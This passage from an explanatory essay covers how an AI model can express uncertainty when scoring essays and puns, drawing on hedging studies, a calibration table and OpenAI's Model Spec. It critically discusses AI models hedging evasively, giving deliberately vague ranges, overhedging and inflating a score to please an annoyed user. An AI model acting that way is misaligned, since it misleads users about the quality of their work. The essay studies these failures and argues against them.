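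When participants saw only the AI's usual messages, they accepted 78% of the wrong placements. The researchers then added a precise description of the piece to each message, and a hedge to the messages about placements they knew were wrong. With these changes, participants accepted 36% of the wrong placements and still accepted 74% of the correct ones.

A real assistant can't tell which of its answers are wrong. When Poelitz and colleagues based the hedges on the model's uncertainty, which barely distinguished right from wrong placements, participants deferred to the hedges but didn't make better decisions. The paper also cites an experiment in which "I'm not sure" made people accept fewer answers but didn't improve their accuracy. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which expressions of uncertainty did improve accuracy, but adds that the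 expressions have to be reliable.

Current models don't meet that condition consistently. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews studies in which models hedged too little, used hedging words inconsistently, and reported confidence averaging 94% whether their explanations were good or bad. It also covers a study in which models were less likely to explain a probability when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious, which is when an explanation matters most.

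Showing uncertainty in more detail doesn't necessarily help either. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), showing a model's uncertainty about individual tokens made people agree with the model more but didn't make them better at finding its errors. People who saw its uncertainty about the relations within an answer clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches, perhaps because they relied on the display instead.

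Readers also feel less doubt once an AI has answered. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer any question, but seldom did when AI advice was available. With advice, their average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 when no money was at stake. An applicant who was unsure about a draft may feel sure after reading "7", whatever caveat follows. The assistant should therefore express its doubts about something specific that the applicant can check, such as a sentence in the third paragraph.

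### Why a caveat on every answer stops informing

If an assistant ends every score with "I could be wrong", the caveat doesn't help readers judge which scores to doubt. Suppose that 20% of the assistant's scores are at least two points away from what a panel of teachers would give. After a reader sees the caveat, the chance that a score is that far off is still 20%. The table shows what happens when the caveat appears only on some scores.

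| Where the caveat appears | Chance of a bad score with it | Chance of a bad score without it |
|---|---|---|
| On every score | 20% | |
| On 55% of bad scores and 45% of the others | 23% | 17% |
| On 80% of bad scores and 10% of the others | 67% | 5% |

The last row is useful because the applicant can rely on a score without a caveat and get a second opinion on a score with one. The middle row resembles the hedges in the puzzle experiment that were based on the model's own uncertainty.

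People may also stop noticing a familiar warning. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) argues that this happens with AI disclaimers, and that some readers take them as a sign of honesty and trust the answer more. The evidence is weak. The study had 52 respondents, and the disclaimer's position made no significant difference. Respondents who saw no disclaimer rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.26 for those who saw a banner at the top, so the question can't have measured that influence well. The argument from the table holds even if readers notice every caveat.

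Occasional refusals don't seem to make the remaining answers more convincing either. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people who used a system that sometimes refused did not see its definite answers as more confident than those of a system that never refused. If an assistant declines to score some essays because they are hard to judge, it has to tell users that its other scores are firmer, because they may not infer this themselves.

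Limitations that apply to every score, such as variation between runs, belong on a help page or with the first score in a conversation. After that, each caveat should be about the essay being scored.

### What OpenAI asks for

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to mention uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake would have serious consequences. Under that rule, an assistant can rate a pun without a caveat but should mention its uncertainty to someone deciding whether to apply to a college.

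A model should use round numbers and words such as "about" for quantities it isn't sure of, and it can give a range where appropriate. In OpenAI's example, a user asks how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age. "Over 100" and "100-150" are acceptable, while "127" is a violation. Models should express doubt in ordinary language and leave out percentages and confidence intervals unless the user or developer asks for them.

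"7.4" breaks the rule, and "about 7" and "6 to 8" follow it. The assistant should save the calculated range of 5.1 to 8.3 for users who want that detail. This is mostly good advice for a chat, where the assistant rarely has evidence to support a percentage. But readers may miss the "about" in "about 7", since they overlooked "around" in front of an official statistic. "A 7, though 6 or 8 would be fair" is harder to miss.

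*Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (2023) argues against rounding an estimate to show uncertainty. If a forecaster puts the chance of a famine declaration in South Sudan at 12%, rounding it to 10% loses part of the estimate. The forecaster can instead keep the 12% and say how easily new information would change it. According to a comment in *Confidence confusion*, though, saying 31.5% misleads most audiences about the forecaster's confidence, while saying 30% misleads them about the best estimate.

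Rounding an essay's score in a chat does little harm. Rounding 7.4 to 7 changes the score by 0.4, much less than the uncertainty of about 1.6 points either way in the earlier example. But the advice to say what would change the estimate is very useful for essays, because the applicant can often make that change.

OpenAI also says that a model asked how many piano tuners work in Chicago should start with "probably about 100" and then give its assumptions. It treats leaving out the assumptions as a violation, but working through them before giving the number as only a minor fault. A score should likewise come first, with the reasons straight after it.

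The same text warns against hedging too much. When a user asks why one company wants to buy another, it counts as a violation to reply that the reasons are hard to know and any answer is speculation. The approved reply gives the likely reasons and adds that neither company has confirmed them. When a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume Rochester, New York, say so and answer. An assistant asked to score an application essay can similarly assume a typical selective college without first asking which one the applicant has in mind.

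OpenAI updated this text again before replacing it in October 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", but they mention no change to the rules on uncertainty.

### Is "7 out of 10" a quantity or an opinion?

A score out of ten looks like a quantity but is often an opinion, so two of OpenAI's rules conflict. Its rule for quantities leads to "probably 6 to 8", while its rule that opinions should sound subjective, not uncertain, leads to "I'd give it a 7".

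The user's purpose usually determines which rule applies. If a student wants to know what mark a teacher will give, the score is a forecast that can be checked against the teacher's mark, so the rule for quantities applies. If an applicant wants to know what the assistant thinks of a draft, there is no outside figure to check the score against, so "I'd give it a 7" is the honest wording.

Calling a score an opinion doesn't keep it the same from one conversation to the next, though, and it doesn't justify a decimal.

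The assistant can follow both rules by separating its opinion from its forecast, as in "I'd give it a 7. An admissions reader could easily go a point either way." Only the second sentence needs a hedge, because it predicts someone else's score.

### Are ranges a way to avoid criticism?

An applicant who gets "6 to 8, depending on the reader" may suspect the assistant of protecting itself, and sometimes that suspicion is fair. A range is harder to prove wrong than a single score, and a hopeful applicant can take it as an 8. Anthropic's constitution for Claude counts deliberately vague answers as a form of dishonesty, and a range can be deliberately vague.

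But a range can also be blunt. An applicant who hears "I'd say 4 or 5" learns that the draft isn't good, and even an optimistic applicant can't take that to mean an 8. A single number can be more evasive, since an assistant that gives almost everything a 7 will rarely offend anyone.

The applicant can judge whether a range is evasive by looking at which scores it rules out, and whether the assistant would rule out different ones for a different essay. If the assistant answers "6 to 8" for 90 essays out of 100, the applicant learns very little from that range. The applicant can test this by pasting a deliberately bad essay into a new conversation, where an honest assistant should give a lower range. A range that stretches only upwards, as in "a 6, maybe even an 8", is another warning sign if a 5 was just as likely.

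Caveats can also be evasive. *Jagged Judges* (2026) grades hedging on a scale from 1 to 5. A 2 has one minor caveat that doesn't much weaken the main point, and a 5 has so many that it's hard to find a clear position. A reply about an essay should usually stay near 2. Its one caveat should give a condition that would change the score, such as "If the college asked you to write about a failure, the essay's score drops to 5, because you never mention one."

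*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier work in which hedged language lowered trust and confident language raised it, even when the answer was wrong. An assistant that admits a 6 would be fair may therefore lose some users to one that announces a 9, so it's hard to see the admission as a way to avoid criticism.

### Replies for four situations

Each of these replies names the standard, gives the main reason and says what would change the score. The first is for someone who wants a rating for the pun "The baker quit because she kneaded a change":

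> I'd give it 7 out of 10 as jokes that make people groan go. It works as soon as you say it aloud, but swapping "need" and "knead" is an old pun. A fresher baking word would make it an 8.

There is no range, because nothing depends on the score.

The applicant is still revising, so the reply needs more detail:

> I'd give this a 7 as a personal essay for a selective college, though a 6 or an 8 would be fair. The opening is vivid, but your third paragraph repeats the second just when I wanted to know what you did next. If you replaced it with one thing you changed afterwards, I'd go up to an 8. If the college set a question, I'd like to see it, because the score could drop if the essay doesn't answer it.

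For a high-stakes request, suppose a British student pastes in some coursework and the mark scheme. The student needs 60 to keep a scholarship and asks whether to submit today or take an extension:

> Under the scheme you pasted, I expect a mark in the 50s or 60s, so I can't tell you whether you'll reach 60. The middle section worries me most. The scheme requires evaluation, but you describe three studies without saying which is the most convincing. Adding that comparison would raise my estimate more than any other change. I suggest taking the extension if you can and showing that section to your tutor, because nobody has checked my marks against your department's.

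The range is wide because models were typically off by about 7 to 11 marks on British coursework. A reply of "58 to 62" would sound more helpful but have no basis. The advice to take the extension doesn't depend on knowing the exact mark.

Finally, the applicant may be tired of ranges and write, "Just give me one number":

> I'd give this a 7 as a personal essay for a selective college. Fixing the repeated third paragraph would make it an 8.

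If the applicant answers "number only", the assistant should reply "7". OpenAI advises that when the best answer won't fit the format a user wants, the model should normally give the best answer that does. The applicant has already seen the reasons and the range. The assistant shouldn't switch to 7.4 to seem more decisive, or to 8 because the applicant sounds annoyed.
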